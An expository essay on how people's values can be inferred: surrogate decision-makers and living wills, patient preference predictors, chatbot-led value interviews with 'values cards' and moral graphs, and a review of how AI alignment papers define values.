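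Bernheim and Rangel accept that their rule is "not universally discerning" and suggest refining it. An economist could disregard choices in which the person misunderstood her options, as Ana would if a label described the stale sandwich as fresh. This seems reasonable, because she would be mistaken about a fact. It is less clear that she made any mistake when she took the cake because she saw it first.

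Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised the search for such mistakes in their 2016 article *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that many behavioural economists picture a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts them. On this view, the economist's job is to remove the distortion. But psychology, they say, gives little reason to think such an agent exists.

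They imagine someone with complete information, unlimited attention and perfect self-control who still has ordinary human feelings. Seeing the cake first might make him want it more, and that wouldn't be an error of reasoning. So even if we corrected all of Ana's reasoning, her preference between cake and fruit might still depend on which she saw first.

The objection is strongest against a manager who puts the fruit first on the grounds that Ana "really" prefers it. It doesn't count against the unrefined rule, which leaves fruit and cake unranked, or against disregarding choices based on a false label. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument that economists who exclude choices made under addiction, or who ask what a fully informed person would choose, need value judgments from outside the person's preferences to decide what counts as addiction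 or full information.

### Deciding for a patient who can't

When a patient is unconscious, someone else has to choose between treatments. Usually a relative does this as the patient's *surrogate*, and the surrogate is usually expected to choose what the patient would have chosen. Researchers test how well surrogates do this by asking competent patients what they would want in various hypothetical illnesses and asking their surrogates to predict the answers.

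David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 such studies in their 2006 review, *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates predicted the patient's treatment preferences correctly 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed those preferences with them.

A score of 68% may be less impressive than it sounds, because if 70% of patients want a treatment, someone who knows nothing about the individual can be right 70% of the time by always answering yes. William Smucker and colleagues found in 2000 that guesses based on what most patients want predicted elderly patients' wishes about as accurately as the patients' own surrogates did. This may be partly because surrogates assume their relatives want what they want themselves. In a study by Angela Fagerlin and colleagues, surrogates' predictions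 were closer to their own wishes than to the patients'.

But it would be unfair to expect surrogates to be 100% accurate, because patients' own answers change. In 2014, Catherine Auriemma and colleagues reviewed studies of how stable people's preferences about end-of-life care are. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same over time. Preferences were generally more stable among seriously ill people than among older people without a serious illness.

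A simple model shows how this limits surrogates. Suppose each patient has a steady inclination and gives the answer that fits it with probability *q* each time. If two answers agree 70% of the time, then:

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.7, so *q* ≈ 0.82

A surrogate who knew every patient's inclination perfectly would therefore predict a single answer correctly only 82% of the time. This model doesn't account for real changes of mind, but it is a reason to compare the 68% with something closer to 82% than to 100%.

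People can state in advance what treatment they would want in a *living will*, which is supposed to make such guesses unnecessary. Fagerlin and the legal scholar Carl Schneider argued in *Enough: The Failure of the Living Will* (2004) that it rarely can. Someone first has to write one, which most Americans had not done. She has to know what she would want in an illness she has never had, and state it clearly. The document then has to reach the people who make the decision, and they have to understand and follow it. If each of these five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, the process would work for only about a third of people.

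Peter Ditto and colleagues tested whether living wills help surrogates predict which treatments a patient would want, in a randomised trial with 401 older outpatients and their chosen surrogates. Some patients filled in a living will for their surrogate to read, and some also discussed it with the surrogate. Neither the living will nor the discussion made the surrogates' predictions significantly more accurate.

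Maria Silveira and colleagues found more favourable evidence in a study of Americans aged 60 or over who died between 2000 and 2006. Among patients who had left written instructions and lost the ability to decide, 83% of those who had asked for limited care received it, as did 97% of those who had asked only for comfort. These figures come from relatives' reports after the death, and some of the patients might have received the same care without a document. Still, they suggest that simple instructions about the general aim of care can work even if detailed predictions fail.

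Fagerlin and Schneider recommend that people legally appoint a surrogate instead. Shalowitz and colleagues found that appointed surrogates don't predict patients' wishes any better, but an appointed surrogate can respond to facts that nobody foresaw, and patients may care who decides as well as what the decision is. In two large American studies of seriously ill or elderly patients, over two-thirds said they would rather have their family and doctor decide about resuscitation than have their own stated preference followed. Ana might value her brother's judgment enough to accept some decisions she wouldn't have made herself.

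### Predicting a patient's answer by computer

If majority preferences predict patients' answers about as well as relatives do, a computer with more information might do better. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*. Researchers would survey many people about treatments, find which characteristics go with which answers, and use these patterns to predict what an incapacitated patient would choose. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version in which a language model would also learn from the patient's own words, such as emails, posts or earlier answers about treatment.

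The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that the survey-based version relies on bare statistics about groups. Courts face a similar problem. Suppose 1,000 people watched a rodeo and 10 paid. A spectator chosen at random very likely didn't pay, but many people think it would be wrong to find him liable on that basis alone. Similarly, if 80% of women of Ana's age and religion would refuse a ventilator, that may seem a poor reason to withhold one from her in particular.

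Defenders can reply that a doctor has to do something, and that ignoring the statistics would make Ana less likely to get the treatment she would want. Relatives also use generalisations, often without noticing. This reply is convincing if the only aim is to match her choice, but weaker if respecting Ana also means acting on her own reasons, which the statistics don't include.

The personalised version partly answers the objection, because it uses Ana's own words. But her emails to her brother may contain jokes, reassurances and views she has since dropped. To learn her values from them, a program needs assumptions about when she was sincere, just as it needs assumptions about when she acted on her values. The program can also learn only from the past. Even if it predicted that the earlier Margo would refuse antibiotics, that would not settle whether her present enjoyment of painting should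 count for more.

The training data also has a problem. Healthy people who fill in a survey are imagining an illness, and their answers may depend on the wording. A predictor that matched 80% of these answers might be less accurate about what people want once they are ill.

Researchers could partly test this by having a computer and a relative predict the choices of the same patients while the patients are still competent, then comparing both sets of predictions with the patients' own answers at several stages of an illness. Even if the computer were more accurate, some patients would still want their family to decide. For those patients, the computer's predictions would be better used to inform the surrogate's decision than to replace it.

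### Asking for the value behind a preference

An interviewer can ask a person for the value behind a verdict, whereas a surrogate or a predictor mainly has to guess the verdict. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used a language model, GPT-4, to conduct such interviews by chat. They define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". For example, when you choose a restaurant for a meal with a close friend, whether it allows the intimacy you want can be a value, because you want to honour or cherish that intimacy, while whether it is open matters only as a means.

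The interviewer finds these criteria by asking people what they pay attention to when they choose. If someone answers with a slogan or a rule, it asks what good thing the rule is meant to protect. If they get stuck, it asks about a time when they lived by the value, or about someone they admire for it and what that person would pay attention to. It then writes a *values card* with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The person can edit the card until they are satisfied.

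Suppose the interviewer asks Ana what "family comes first" means to her. She might say that she looks for signs that her brother is in trouble he hasn't admitted, and for ways to help him that leave him better able to manage alone. A false reference might serve neither purpose, in which case putting family first would conflict with honesty less than her slogan suggested. Or she might say that she looks for chances to show she is on his side whatever he has done, and then the conflict would remain. An observer who knew only that she refused to lie could not tell which she meant.

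Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 Americans who were representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions for a chatbot and discussed what the chatbot should consider in its answer. One question came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another came from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and the third asked about the weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The median session took 15 minutes.

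Nearly all participants (97%) ended up with a values card, including some who began with slogans such as "Abortion is murder", and 89.1% felt well represented by the process. People whose first answers were more ideological were no less likely to say that the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. Participants also rated the method higher than two comparable samples rated an online platform where people vote on each other's short statements.

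These results show that people liked their cards, but the cards may still have been inaccurate. A fluent summary can seem right to someone who has never thought about the matter, and by approving it she may adopt a value that came from the model. The researchers could test this by offering some people a well-written card from another participant's interview. If they approved it almost as often as their own, approval would be poor evidence that the interviewer had found their values.

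One result in the study makes this test more important. Participants saw cards from their own question mixed with cards from the other two, and selected those they thought would be wise to apply. They selected 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values carry over to new situations. But the cards may be so agreeable that they seem to suit any situation, and the software had already picked cards similar to the participant's own.

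The definition also excludes some of what people wanted to say. Edelman and colleagues report that people who first wanted to tell the girl "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" turned out to care about things like opportunities for her to consult trusted mentors. A card about mentors leaves out the moral claim of someone who thinks abortion kills a child, though mentors may be what mattered to these people. Two opponents could therefore both approve the card without resolving their disagreement.

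### Which of two values is wiser

The researchers also tried to combine people's values without simply counting votes. GPT-4 wrote short stories in which someone switches from living by one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The result was a *moral graph* with 85 values and 100 arrows.

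The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages. A value ranks higher if people judge it wiser than other highly ranked values. If some participants judge A wiser than B and others judge D wiser than A, the votes for A also count indirectly in favour of D, even if nobody compared D with B. This is reasonable only if people who compared D with B would generally judge D wiser, and the researchers say that this assumption needs more testing.

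The PageRank ranking gave some weight to relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance. Participants said they had had or considered an abortion in 60 conversations, and their most common card, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of these. As the researchers counted more votes, the card rose to the top of the PageRank list but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes. The result is promising, but it concerns one value and one question.

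The stories are a more serious weakness. GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could test this by having GPT-4 also write a story in which someone moves in the opposite direction. If participants called both changes wise, the arrows would show only that participants found the stories persuasive. In the study, 89% of participants thought their value had ended up in a fair place in the graph, but the same stories could have led them to approve.

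The study was also limited in scope. All the participants were American, and they discussed what a chatbot should consider when advising a stranger. Ana, for example, might want the chatbot to give a troubled girl every option, but rely only on her faith if she were in the girl's position. The method also doesn't resolve cases where the arrows form a circle, which happened once, on a small scale.

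*Full-Stack Alignment* argues more generally for describing values in this structured way, with what it calls *thick models of value*. A preference for work over family looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. Plain text can be just as uninformative. If a student asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction "be helpful" doesn't specify whether helping means supplying them, refusing, or explaining the concepts.

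Edelman and colleagues also argue that nobody can learn a person's values from comparisons without some prior idea of what values are, because there are infinitely many comparisons to choose from. To find out whether Ana values integrity, an interviewer has to know that choices between truth and kindness are worth asking about. Structured interviews therefore also need normative assumptions, but some of these are explicit, so other people can challenge them.

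They describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical". Their main worked example is the interview study, whose three authors all co-wrote the later paper. They leave open whether values collected this way can reliably guide an AI system's behaviour in ways people would endorse, and how to tell real help with moral thinking from subtle manipulation.

### What alignment papers mean by values

*Alignment* research tries to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how papers in this field use the word "values". They began with four influential papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept the 94 that focused on aligning AI to values. At least two of the researchers read each paper and answered the same 13 questions about it.

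Of the papers reviewed, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. Only 9% treated values as principles. Although 90% treated values as measurable, 91% did not say which group's values the system should follow.

The figure for preferences is more reliable than the figure for definitions. Readers agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, and 75.1% of the time on whether it defined values. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.47 for preferences and principles but only 0.22 for definitions. Readers often disagreed about what counts as defining a value, perhaps because the word is used so loosely.

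The sample also favours papers that use preferences. The four starting papers are all closely connected with training AI systems on human feedback, typically people's choices between two outputs, so papers that cite them will tend to use preferences too. Papers that approach values through ethics or anthropology are less likely to cite them. The sample stops in 2024, so it can't show whether newer papers define their terms more carefully.

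Researchers can rely on preferences and still be clear about what they have measured. In one of the four starting papers, Long Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 language model on people's rankings of its answers. They state that this aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the people hired to rank the answers and the researchers themselves, and that these preferences don't represent human values more broadly.
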